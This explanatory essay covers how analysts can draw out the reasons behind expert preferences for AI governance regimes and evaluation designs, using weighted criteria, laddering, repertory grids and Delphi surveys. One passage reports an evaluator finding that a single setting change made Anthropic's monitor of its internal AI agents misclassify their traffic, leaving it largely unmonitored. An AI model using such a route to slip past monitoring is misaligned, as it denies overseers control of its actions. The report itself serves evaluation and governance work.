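# Eliciting the reasons behind expert preferences for AI governance and evaluation designs

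## Options, criteria and weights

Governments, companies and research bodies often ask experts which artificial intelligence (AI) rules or testing methods they favour. Eliciting the reasons behind these preferences means also asking why, and recording the answers carefully enough for others to use. The methods for doing this come mostly from decision analysis, the study of how people can choose sensibly between options that are good in different respects. The need for expert advice on AI policy is growing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes American states that are already legislating for outside checks on AI, although few people have worked out how to set up the bodies that would do the checking. Much of that work will probably depend on expert judgement.

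### Governance regimes and evaluation designs

A governance regime is a set of rules and institutions that sets out what developers or users of AI must do, who checks that they do it, and what happens afterwards. Two American measures of 2026 both rely on outsiders to do the checking but differ in what they require. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California's SB 813 lets organisations earn an official designation as independent verifiers if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but, as Kalkar and colleagues note, it does not require developers to hire one. An expert could reasonably favour the Illinois approach because it compels companies to act, or the Californian one because nobody yet knows which auditors are good.

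An evaluation design specifies what to test in an AI system, how to test it, and who does the testing. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, define AI evaluation as "measuring and anticipating the behavioural properties of AI systems" and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use. A benchmark, one common design, gives every system the same tasks and produces a summary figure, such as the share of correct answers, which makes systems easy to compare. In red-teaming, people or automated agents attack a system to try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the testers care more about the worst result than the average one. Burden and colleagues also classify evaluations by purpose, such as comparing systems, understanding them, or obtaining assurance that they are safe. Two experts with different purposes may therefore prefer different designs even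 if they agree on all the facts.

A regime can include an evaluation design, as the Illinois regime does with its yearly audit. *Option* here means anything an expert compares with alternatives in one exercise, whether a single governance measure, a whole regime or an evaluation design.

### What a bare vote leaves out

Suppose a ministry asks two experts who should test a developer's next model, and both choose outside evaluators working inside the company. The first expert thinks people on the premises can examine internal systems that nobody can inspect properly from a distance. The second thinks outsiders will report what employees would keep quiet. The ministry then learns that the company intends to remove unfavourable findings from the evaluators' reports. The second expert's reason no longer applies, so he may well switch to another option, while the first expert's reason mostly still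 holds. The ministry could not have predicted this difference from their identical votes.

The case is plausible. In September 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, committed to embedding independent evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues already regard tensions over publication as a threat to the evaluators' independence. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that the developer have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information and that the evaluators keep editorial control. If a ministry knows its experts' reasons, it can tell which experts would withdraw their support if a company refused those terms.

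A vote without reasons is just as unhelpful when a new case comes up. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a company may use the same AI model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and that perhaps only the screening needs independent verification. An expert who votes for an outside audit of the screening tool has not said what she would want for the email tool. Her preference probably carries over if she distrusts the developer's own tests of the model, but not if her reason was that rejected applicants can hardly contest the decision.

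Standard theories of choice have often omitted this information. Dietrich and List (2010) observe in *Where do preferences come from?* that rational choice theory usually treats a person's preferences as fixed and given from outside. In their model, a person's preferences depend on whichever properties of the options motivate her, and can change as new properties become salient. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* adds a "weighing relation", which determines how combinations of reasons compare. Because properties can recombine in options that nobody has yet offered, Dietrich and List (2016) argue in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* that their framework can help predict choices in situations no one has observed. This formal account of how reasons could generate preferences does not guarantee that an expert can correctly name the properties that motivate her.

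### Three designs and three criteria

The following example illustrates the remaining terms. It is invented, and its numbers are not estimates about real evaluators. A ministry wants advice on how to test a developer's next model and has three evaluation designs to choose from. Under the developer's own testing, the company's employees evaluate the model. Under an outside audit, an independent firm reviews documents and tests the model from outside the company. Embedded outside evaluators are independent people who have much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees, and they typically work in the developer's offices.

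A *reason* is what an expert says in favour of or against an option. It may state a fact (embedded evaluators can inspect the company's monitoring systems), set a condition (the developer's own testing will do if time is short) or name a criterion (an auditor is more independent). A *criterion* is a respect in which options are better or worse. The example has three:

- *Finding danger* is the chance that the design brings to light a dangerous ability or a broken safeguard that is really there.
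- *Independence* is the evaluators' freedom from the developer in matters of pay, access and publication.
- *Speed* is the time from the decision to test to the first usable result, with less time counting as better.

An evaluation design's ability to find danger should be a separate criterion from its independence, because outsiders with no motive to look away can still only find what they have the means to look for. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists two separate benefits of giving outside evaluators more access: better evaluations, which can expose a company's blind spots, and greater trust from the public and others outside. Charnock and colleagues describe how, in March 2026, one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal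 AI agents. METR discovered that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. By METR's account, the flaw was far from obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an auditor with no ties to the company could easily have missed it.

### Scores, weights and the additive rule

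A *score* records how well an option does on one criterion, from 0 for the worst option in the set to 100 for the best. In the example, embedded evaluators score 100 on finding danger, the developer's own testing 60 and the outside audit 0. On independence, the audit scores 100, the developer's own testing 0 and embedded evaluators 70, because they work on the company's premises with its permission. On speed, the developer's own testing scores 100, the audit 60 and embedded evaluators 0.

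Each design is best on one criterion and worst on another. No design *dominates* another by being at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If one did, the ministry could drop the dominated design. Because none does, the experts have to say how much each criterion matters in this choice.

An expert's *weight* on a criterion is the share of the total value that she gives to moving from the worst score to the best on that criterion. Her weights sum to 1, and an analyst obtains them by asking her to compare these moves. Expert 1 on the ministry's panel gives finding danger 0.5, independence 0.3 and speed 0.2. Moving from the worst design to the best on finding danger is therefore worth as much to her as making the same move on both independence and speed.

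Scoring options is a question of fact, while weighting criteria is a question of value. In the British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), subject experts advise on how the options perform, preferably from objective evidence, and the people who represent the decision supply the preferences. One person may fill both roles, as Expert 1 does. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which applies a weighted framework to AI policy, draws on structured interviews with 24 experts and acknowledges that no such framework can be neutral about values.

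The *additive rule* combines the two. For each option, multiply the score on every criterion by the weight of that criterion and add up the results:

V = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (wₙ × sₙ)

Here V is the option's total, s₁ its score on the first criterion, w₁ the weight of that criterion, and n the number of criteria. For Expert 1 the sums are:

- Developer's own testing: (0.5 × 60) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 100) = 30 + 0 + 20 = 50
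- Outside audit: (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 100) + (0.2 × 60) = 0 + 30 + 12 = 42
- Embedded outside evaluators: (0.5 × 100) + (0.3 × 70) + (0.2 × 0) = 50 + 21 + 0 = 71

| | Finding danger | Independence | Speed | Expert 1's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expert 1's weights* | *0.5* | *0.3* | *0.2* | |
| Developer's own testing | 60 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Outside audit | 0 | 100 | 60 | 42 |
| Embedded outside evaluators | 100 | 70 | 0 | 71 |

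A *ranking* is the order of the options by their totals. In Expert 1's ranking, embedded evaluators come first, the developer's own testing second and the outside audit last.

A score of 0 in the table means that an option is the worst in this set on that criterion, not that it has no value. The British Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) likens such scores to the Celsius scale and gives the example of a family choosing a toaster. The family had already excluded every model outside the top two ratings for even toasting, so models with the second-best rating scored 0 for evenness. The winning toaster, with a total of 70, scored 0 for drawbacks.

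The same holds for speed in the ministry's example. Suppose that the developer's own testing takes 2 weeks, the audit 6 and embedded evaluators 12. Scaled linearly over that range, these times give the scores of 100, 60 and 0. If somebody proposes a fourth design that takes 22 weeks, embedded evaluators rise from 0 to 50 on speed, although they work no faster. The analyst would then have to ask about the weight of speed again, since it would cover a wider range. A score of 100 also doesn't mean that a design is perfect. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in 2026 investigating an incident, they could not query the model involved.

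Therefore, only the differences between totals are meaningful, as the Government Analysis Function insists. Expert 1 values the step from the developer's own testing up to embedded evaluators (21 points) more than twice as much as the step from the audit up to the developer's own testing (8 points). But her totals of 71 for embedded evaluators and 42 for the audit do not mean that embedded evaluators are 1.7 times as good.

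The additive rule also assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, at a rate that stays the same whatever the other scores are. Some experts do not think that way. One might say that independence is worth a good deal, but only if the evaluators can find something. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to take notice when someone hesitates over a judgement because "it depends" on another criterion, since the rule may then misrepresent that person's view. An expert may also apply a *veto*, a minimum on one criterion that no strength elsewhere can make up for, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

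### Stated and operative criteria

So far, Expert 1's weights have come from her own account. A *stated criterion* is one that an expert says she used, and an *operative criterion* is one that her choices show made a difference. The distinction applies even to people who have never assigned numerical weights because, as the Department for Communities and Local Government notes, nearly all decisions imply some weighting, though perhaps an implicit and inconsistent one.

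Suppose Expert 1 explains her ranking with one word, independence. This explains why she prefers embedded evaluators to the developer's own testing. They gain 20 points on finding danger (0.5 × 40) and lose 20 on speed (0.2 × 100), so their whole lead comes from the 21 points they gain on independence (0.3 × 70). It doesn't explain why she prefers them to the audit, because in that comparison they lose 9 points on independence (0.3 × 30) and win by gaining 50 on finding danger. A ministry that relied on her explanation to choose between only the audit and embedded evaluators would pick the audit, which is worse by 29 points under her own weights.

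An expert can honestly name a main concern that had little effect on her choice. In the toaster example, the father, Fred, says he cares most about even toasting. His daughter replies that every model on the shortlist toasts evenly enough, so the remaining difference hardly matters, and the family gives evenness 15 points out of 100 against 30 for price. Fred may well be right about what he values in toasters generally, but evenness does little to separate these ones. An AI expert who calls safety her chief concern may be in Fred's position if her options are about equally safe. She may also leave out a criterion that did sway her because she takes it for granted.

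An analyst cannot tell from Expert 1's first choice alone which criteria drove it. Someone who weighted the three criteria equally would also put embedded evaluators first, with about 57 points against 53 for each of the other designs. The ministry would need to see more of their choices to distinguish that person from Expert 1.

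## Setting the question and drawing out the reasons

Expert 1 explained her ranking in one word because nobody asked her for more. An analyst who wants fuller reasons must decide what to ask, whom to ask and which assumptions to set before choosing a technique to elicit those reasons.

### What the question asks

Suppose the ministry asks its panel whether embedded outside evaluators are a good way to test a model. The experts could take that in at least five ways:

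- *Effective*: would the evaluators find a dangerous ability if the model had one?
- *Feasible*: do enough qualified people exist, and can the ministry get them through the door?
- *Desirable*: should the ministry want this design, once it has counted the costs?
- *Likely*: will it happen?
- *Important*: how much depends on getting this right?

One person can consistently think a design would be effective but not feasible. If half the panel answers about effectiveness and the other half about feasibility, the tally will show a disagreement that may not exist. The reasons will be misleading too, because "they can see the internal systems" and "there aren't enough of them" look like opposing arguments but answer different questions.

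Similar-sounding questions can produce different priorities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey separately over several rounds, usually see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own. This study asked how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be over five years, and which three risks worried the experts most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a worry but twentieth in severity. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because experts could choose any risk as a worry but rated severity only in fields they knew. Even so, a ministry that mistook one ranking for the other would set different priorities.

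In the same study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts who was responsible for dealing with each risk, and defined responsibility as a mixture of ability, duty and causal influence. They acknowledge that they did not separate these. If an expert gives governments the top rating, a reader can't tell whether she thinks they can act or merely that they should.

Specialists can overlook an ambiguity in a question. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models to simulate experts in a repeat of an earlier study, in which nine human experts estimated how AI would change the damage from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The experts were asked for the mean ransom across all successful attacks. Read literally, this includes victims who pay nothing, which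 lowers the mean to about $165,000. The human experts all answered as if only paying victims counted, so their answers did not reveal the ambiguity. Most of the simulated experts, however, started from the lower figure. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to cover only victims who pay, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

A small pilot takes little effort and can catch problems in a survey before it goes out. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while filling in the survey. The team learned that its $10 billion threshold for a "catastrophic" financial loss was too low, since some of the risks already cost more than that in a year, and raised it to $100 billion.

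### Which conditions hold

An expert who favours outside audits may be picturing audits that a regulator enforces with fines. Another may oppose them because she pictures a company picking its own auditor. Unless the question specifies such conditions, each expert will assume her own, often without saying so.

The Delphi study shows how much a stated condition can change experts' estimates. For each risk in their field, experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths). They did this for one scenario in which organisations and governments carry on as they are and "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations", and for another in which they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". Under the first scenario, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least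 a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Under the second, only five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

The drop from 18 to five makes the change look larger than it was. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% as a convenient reference level, and they warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below it. All 24 risks stayed above 5% with mitigations, and mean severity fell by only about half a point or less on the five-point scale. The same people rated both scenarios, so some may have lowered their figures because the wording of the second one led them to.

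The reductions were uneven, and an analyst can ask why. The chance of catastrophe from competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%, but the chance from centralised power fell only from 18% to 11%. One expert explained the smaller drop by saying that those who build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures can hardly reverse this. Asking experts for a rating under two conditions, and then for the reason behind the difference, shows what they think a remedy can and can't do.

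However, it is unclear exactly which mitigations the experts had in mind. The team kept the second scenario brief to avoid anchoring people on figures that would mean little to them, and it acknowledges that different experts may have imagined different policies. That seems reasonable for a broad comparison of risks, but it would not suit a ministry collecting reasons, since an expert who writes that mitigations will fall short could mean voluntary pledges or compulsory licensing. The study did not ask whether particular mitigations would work or were feasible, so its figures don't support any one governance option over another. Other studies have examined governance measures directly, including a survey of 76 experts and a European Policy Delphi (a Delphi study meant to bring out opposing positions rather than consensus).

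The ministry could put its question like this: "Which of these three designs should we require for the developer's next model, assuming that the developer may not release the model until the results are in, the law guarantees the testers the access we have described, and the developer may remove only sensitive technical details from their report?" Each condition settles something that experts might otherwise assume for themselves. The analyst can then relax one condition at a time. If an expert stops favoring embedded evaluators once the developer may delete findings, she has revealed one of her reasons without having to state it.

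### Whom to ask

The definition of an expert limits which reasons the ministry can hear. Saeri and colleagues accepted people who had worked for two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government agency, or had made three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Among those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Nine people worked for frontier AI companies and twelve for governments. About four-fifths of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and two were in Africa. Experts chose their own fields, so the number rating each risk varied from 34 to 163. The smallest group rated environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

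A panel like this can say a good deal about risk in general, but for the ministry's question it would have too few people who have tested models inside a company and know what embedded evaluators could get access to. It would also leave out most of the people whom a badly tested model might harm. The experts in the Delphi study judged AI users and the affected public most vulnerable, but only specialists met the study's entry requirements.

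Some experts also stand to gain from the ministry's choice. Audit firms would benefit from one option, evaluation organisations from another, and the developer's safety team from the third. Excluding them all would leave out many of the people who know the facts. It seems better to invite them and record each person's interest beside their reasons. If an auditor says that employees can't be trusted to report bad news, the ministry should look for evidence from someone who doesn't sell audits.

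The right panel size depends on whether the ministry is counting votes or collecting reasons. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025), six sleep specialists rated 20 statements about chronic insomnia and justified each rating. A facilitator sorted the justifications into seven types, such as published evidence, experience and practicality. By the fifth specialist, new types and new lines of reasoning had stopped appearing. But all six shared a profession, and one facilitator decided what counted as new. A panel with rival interests would probably need more people to reach that point.

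Speed and Metwally also compared senior and less experienced practitioners of strength training. The less experienced group leaned the same way as the senior panel in 65% of responses, but only 38% of their justifications followed the senior panel's reasoning. A loosely chosen panel may therefore vote roughly as senior experts would but give rather different reasons. However, the comparison uses the senior panel as its standard, so a good reason the seniors missed would have counted against whoever gave it.

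### Why simulated experts can't supply the reasons

Convening an expert panel takes time and money, and some researchers propose having language models play the experts. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) have a single model play five energy specialists who argue and then reach agreement. They also use a simulated workshop to produce the criteria and weights for choosing between energy pathways, and they say this leaves a transparent audit trail of the value judgements behind the choice. The transcript is more than 250,000 words long, but it is hard to tell whose values it records.

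In a more serious test of the idea, Lorenz and Fritz gave each simulated expert a persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and ran panels of five through two rounds. One task was to estimate attackers' chances of successfully developing malware with help from AI systems of varying ability. The simulated panels did respectably at producing estimates. The panel running on GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and a panel running on Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the same human panel by 12.8. Two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

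Language models are less impressive at simulating different people. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of expert persona. Personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts had seen a summary of the group's views, these gaps shrank to 0.5 and 4.4 points respectively. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that groups of language models start a deliberation with about a third of the diversity of human groups. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, found that simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups they were copying, by 34 to 44 percentage points in two comparisons.

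The written reasons also have problems. On the ransom question, four of the five simulated experts on Claude Opus 4.1 started from $165,000 but never mentioned it in their explanations, which used phrases like "modest increases" instead. Lorenz and Fritz found the figure only in the model's reasoning traces, the working text it produces before an answer. In the insomnia study, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned the same way as the six specialists on 19 of 20 statements, but none of its reasons drew on experience or practicality, or depended on the stage of treatment. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), which concerns consumers rather than experts, describes a person who doubted that a product's plant-based ingredients could protect well enough. A model simulating such a person may count the natural ingredients in the product's favour because the product description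 presents them as a benefit. A model playing an expert on embedded evaluators could similarly repeat the case made in policy papers.

Results for simulated experts also vary between tasks. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) compared models' answers with those of six human security experts and found little similarity, and in most cases none. It recommends simulation for exploring ideas and generating hypotheses, not for replacing individual judgements.

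Better models may narrow many of these gaps, but the ministry would still have to ask Expert 1 herself whether she would withdraw her support if the company could delete findings. Simulated panels are more useful for rehearsal. As the ransom question shows, they can expose an ambiguity in a question before a real panel sees it. They could also suggest criteria for the analyst to consider.

### Comment boxes and interviews

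A comment box is the easiest way to collect reasons. The ministry asks on its form, "Which design do you prefer, and why?" and Expert 1 types, "Embedded evaluators. Companies shouldn't mark their own homework." This takes her a minute, and the ministry can send the form to hundreds of people. But her comment, like her one-word answer, doesn't show why she passed over the outside audit.

Some experts explain their answers in detail. In the Delphi study, one gave unfair discrimination by AI a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm. The expert explained both numbers by writing that biased systems for hiring, credit and healthcare were spreading without safeguards and might shut out whole groups for years. Many comments contain far less. In the human ransomware study, by Lorenz and Fritz's count, experts left 13% of the comment cells blank, and the comments they did write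 averaged 234 characters, about two short sentences. A blank may mean that the expert had no particular reason, or only that she was tired. The analyst can get more from the same box by asking a narrower question, such as "Why this design rather than your second choice?"

An interviewer can challenge an expert's choice on the spot. She might say to Expert 1, "The audit is more independent than the embedded evaluators. Why not choose the audit?" Expert 1 replies, "Because an auditor outside the building won't know where to look." The interviewer can now record finding danger as one of Expert 1's reasons. She should also note that Expert 1 gave this reason only when challenged, since people can invent reasons to defend a choice they have already made.

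Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, describe a fuller procedure, which Keeney used with 12 executives at Seagate Software. They define an objective as something a person wants to achieve by a decision, which others call a criterion. Keeney first invited each executive to talk freely about hopes and plans for the company, and wrote down every statement that implied an objective. He then raised subjects the executive had barely touched, such as customers, shareholders and personal ambitions. Afterwards each executive received a written list to correct, with a diagram showing which objectives served which others. Each conversation took about an hour, so a panel of 272 people would require about seven 40-hour weeks of conversations, plus time for sorting and checking.

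Interview results also depend heavily on the interviewer. If she asks one expert follow-up questions about independence and another about cost, the two will seem to care about different things. A fixed list of topics helps, provided she uses it only after the expert has finished speaking freely.

### Laddering

In laddering, the interviewer asks the expert why something she wants matters to her, then asks the same about her answer, and continues until she names something she values for its own sake. This separates means from ends, which the analyst can't do for her because the same objective may be a means for one person and an end for another. In an example from Bond and colleagues, some people want to know more only so they can earn a higher salary, while others simply enjoy knowing things.

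The interviewer asks Expert 1 why independence matters. She answers, "Because a company can lean on its own staff to tone down a report." The interviewer asks why that matters, and she says, "Because then you might never hear about a dangerous ability." Asked once more, she says, "Because people could get hurt." Preventing that harm is an end in itself, so the interviewer has no reason to ask again.

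On this ladder, independence matters only because it helps reveal danger. If that were its whole value, giving it a separate weight from the criterion of finding danger would risk counting one concern twice. To check, the interviewer asks, "Suppose the company's own testers found and reported everything that outsiders would. Would you still want outsiders?" Expert 1 says yes, because nobody should have to take a company's word about its own product. She therefore has a second reason to value independence, and it stays on the list as a separate criterion.

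A ladder from speed helps in deciding how to score it. Expert 1 wants quick results because the company's staff are already using the model, and a fault can go on doing damage until someone finds it. Every week of delay matters to her, so a score that falls steadily with time fits her reason. If she had said that the minister needs an answer before a debate in parliament, a result two weeks before the debate would be as good as one eight weeks before it.

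Laddering adds only a few minutes per criterion, but it can annoy people. An expert who is tired of being asked why may offer a noble-sounding end just to stop the questions. The top of the ladder is also of little use for ranking the designs, since all three are supposed to keep people from getting hurt. Usable criteria tend to be a rung or two lower. The interviewer can go back down by asking how Expert 1 would recognise an independent tester, which should lead to checkable matters such as who pays and who controls publication. Because every ladder starts from something the expert has mentioned, laddering can easily miss her other concerns.

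### The repertory grid

The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly developed in the 1950s, suits experts who find it hard to name their criteria. The interviewer presents three options and asks how two are alike and differ from the third, instead of asking the expert what matters.

The ministry's three designs make only one set of three, but the interviewer can pair them in three ways. The interviewer first asks what the audit and the embedded evaluators share that the developer's own testing lacks. "The testers don't work for the company," says Expert 1. The interviewer then asks what the developer's own testing and the embedded evaluators share that the audit lacks, and the expert answers, "They can look inside the company's systems." Finally, the interviewer asks how the developer's own testing and the audit differ from the embedded evaluators. The expert says, "You'd have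 a result within six weeks instead of twelve. And you wouldn't have outsiders reading trade secrets."

Expert 1 then rates each design on each difference. In the grid below, 5 means that the first description fits the design well, and 1 means that the second does. The ratings, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Difference named by Expert 1 | Developer's own testing | Outside audit | Embedded outside evaluators |
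|---|---|---|---|
| Testers free of the company / tied to it | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Testers inside the systems / outside them | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Quick result / slow result | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Trade secrets protected / exposed | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The second row raises a question, because embedded evaluators and employees have the same rating for access, but Expert 1 scored embedded evaluators at 100 on finding danger and the developer's own testing at only 60. When asked what besides access explains the gap, she says that employees share the blind spots of the colleagues who built the safeguards. She had not given this reason before, and the ministry can look into it.

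The last two rows are identical. In a large grid, this might suggest that Expert 1 treats speed and secrecy as parts of one broader idea, such as convenience for the company. With only three designs, it could easily be a coincidence. Adding designs would help, but the work grows quickly. Six designs make 20 possible sets of three, though the interviewer would normally use only some of them, and rating six designs on eight differences takes 48 judgements.

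A grid shows which differences an expert notices, but she may not care about all of them. When the interviewer asks whether trade secrets affect her ranking, Expert 1 says they don't. The grid can also miss what the options have in common. All three designs test the model before its release, so comparing them is unlikely to raise the question of who monitors it afterwards.

### What people leave off their own lists

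Benjamin Franklin complained in 1772 that the reasons for and against a difficult choice never come to mind all at once. Bond and colleagues measured the size of this problem in three studies. Business students listed every objective that mattered to them in an important decision, then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives. They ticked those relevant to them and marked which of the ticked items matched something they had already written. The ticked items without a match were objectives they had recognised but not thought of.

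The first two studies concerned a choice of business school that participants had already made. The third concerned a summer internship that they were still trying to choose. They had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

| Decision | Participants analysed | Relevant objectives they had listed (average) | Relevant objectives they only recognised (average) |
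|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, first study | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, second study | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, people had missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. Many of the missed objectives were important. In the first study, 10% had not listed the objective they later ranked as most important, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. The second study left about a week between the listing and the ranking, so that people would be less likely to remember which objectives they had listed. In that study, 35% had missed their most important objective and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. In the internship study, people gave an average rating of 6.8 out of 9 to the objectives they had missed but later recognised as relevant, and 7.4 to those they had listed.

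Laziness doesn't seem to explain the result. In the first study, the people who listed the fewest objectives were not the ones who later recognised the most. The executives in the Seagate interviews were motivated and had expert help, but each mentioned on average only 14 of the 39 specific objectives (36%) in their combined list. This evidence is weaker because the executives endorsed the combined list as a group and did not each tick the items that mattered to them.

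None of these people were AI experts judging public policy. An AI expert who has written about independent testing for years may well list more of her criteria, or may list only the few she always writes about. The internship study gives some reason to doubt that more time to think would be enough.

The remedy is to follow the design of the studies and have the expert list her criteria without help, then tick any she missed on a master list. The analyst can build the master list by pooling many people's answers, as Keeney did at Seagate. Suppose Expert 1 writes down independence and speed, then ticks finding danger on the ministry's list, a criterion to which she gives half of her total weight. Without the list, the ministry might have compared the options on independence and speed alone. With the same relative weights (0.6 for independence and 0.4 for speed), the audit would have won easily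 with 84 points, against 42 for embedded evaluators and 40 for the developer's own testing.

### Does the list put words in the expert's mouth?

Ticking a box takes no effort, and few experts would want to tell a ministry that they don't care about fairness. A sceptic could argue that the master list, which is meant to uncover the experts' criteria, instead supplies them.

Bond and colleagues reply that their participants answered anonymously, and that people who ticked items just to look thorough would be unlikely to have rated them so highly. Participants were also fairly selective, ticking about half of each master list. In the internship study, the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the final rating. It averaged only 2.9 out of 9, while improving communication skills, which only five people had ticked, averaged 4.7.

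This is a good answer to the charge that people tick boxes for show, but it is less convincing against the possibility that reading a list changes what people consider important. Someone may see "alumni support" on the list, find it sensible, and sincerely rate it as important, although she had never considered it before. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high rating whether an objective was forgotten or new. Bond and colleagues also say they have no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions.

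The analyst should still show the expert a master list of criteria, because unaided answers are biased towards whatever comes to mind first. If the expert writes her own list beforehand, the analyst also has an answer that the master list can't have influenced. The analyst should record the two sets of criteria separately, as "named" and "recognised", and include a few plausible decoys in the master list to see whether the expert ticks everything. For each recognised criterion, the analyst can ask which option it favours and whether it would change the ranking. An expert who can't answer probably ticked the criterion just to be agreeable.

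Gentler prompts may recover some of the missing criteria without suggesting specific answers. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw the names of general categories. They also did so when experimenters warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. A few sample objectives helped less. The ministry could therefore say to Expert 1, "Most people miss something important at this stage. Think about the public, the company and the evaluators themselves," and show her the master list only after she has tried again.

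## Reasons experts give for AI governance measures

Researchers have mostly used surveys rather than interviews to ask experts about AI governance. A 2023 survey collected ratings without reasons. Two 2024 studies added comment boxes, and the comments show which criteria the experts considered and help explain several results that look contradictory.

### Fifty practices and no reasons

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts to rate their agreement with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These labs were companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The experts worked mainly at these labs, at universities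 and in civil society. Half of them finished the survey within 11 minutes.

On average, 85.2% of the experts supported each practice and 4.6% opposed it. Support reached 98% for assessing a model's risks before release, testing it for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits, restricting how people may use it, and red-teaming. Even the least popular practice, notifying other labs before releasing a powerful model, had a positive average rating of 0.4.

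Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised the level of agreement. An expert can support outside audits without deciding what the auditors may see or what happens when a model fails. A panel like this might tell the ministry that all three of its designs are good ideas, which would do little to help it choose between them.

The researchers did not ask why experts agreed or disagreed, which they list as a limitation, so they could only guess at the reasons for the weaker results. They write that experts may have thought it undesirable, or merely infeasible, for labs to notify one another. A quarter answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management (a company-wide system for handling risks), probably because many had never heard of it. Registering large training runs with the state averaged only 1.1, perhaps because the statement didn't specify which part of the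 state. A government could resolve that ambiguity by naming an agency, but it would be harder to address the objections of experts who think that notifying competitors is a bad idea.

Lab employees gave higher agreement ratings on average (1.54) than respondents in civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). They may have understood the technology better, or they may have recognised things their employers already did, and the ratings are consistent with both explanations.

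### What 76 experts said about 27 measures

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts for their reasons in a survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. In August 2024 they surveyed 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. They had invited 303 people, and another 29 started the long questionnaire but did not finish it. Four-fifths of the 76 worked at universities or non-profit organisations, and only 7.9% worked in industry.

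The experts considered 27 measures that developers of large general-purpose models could take. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks drawn from the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN threats, and bias and discrimination. They could give reasons in a box after each measure. The experts then picked the ten measures that they thought would work best in combination and explained their choice. Their comments filled about 120 pages.

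Eight measures did well on both tasks. Each was in more than 40% of the experts' lists of ten, and outside audits were in nearly two-thirds. The percentages below show each measure's lowest and highest support across the risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would effectively reduce a risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
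| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59–79% |
| Limits on intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51–78% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

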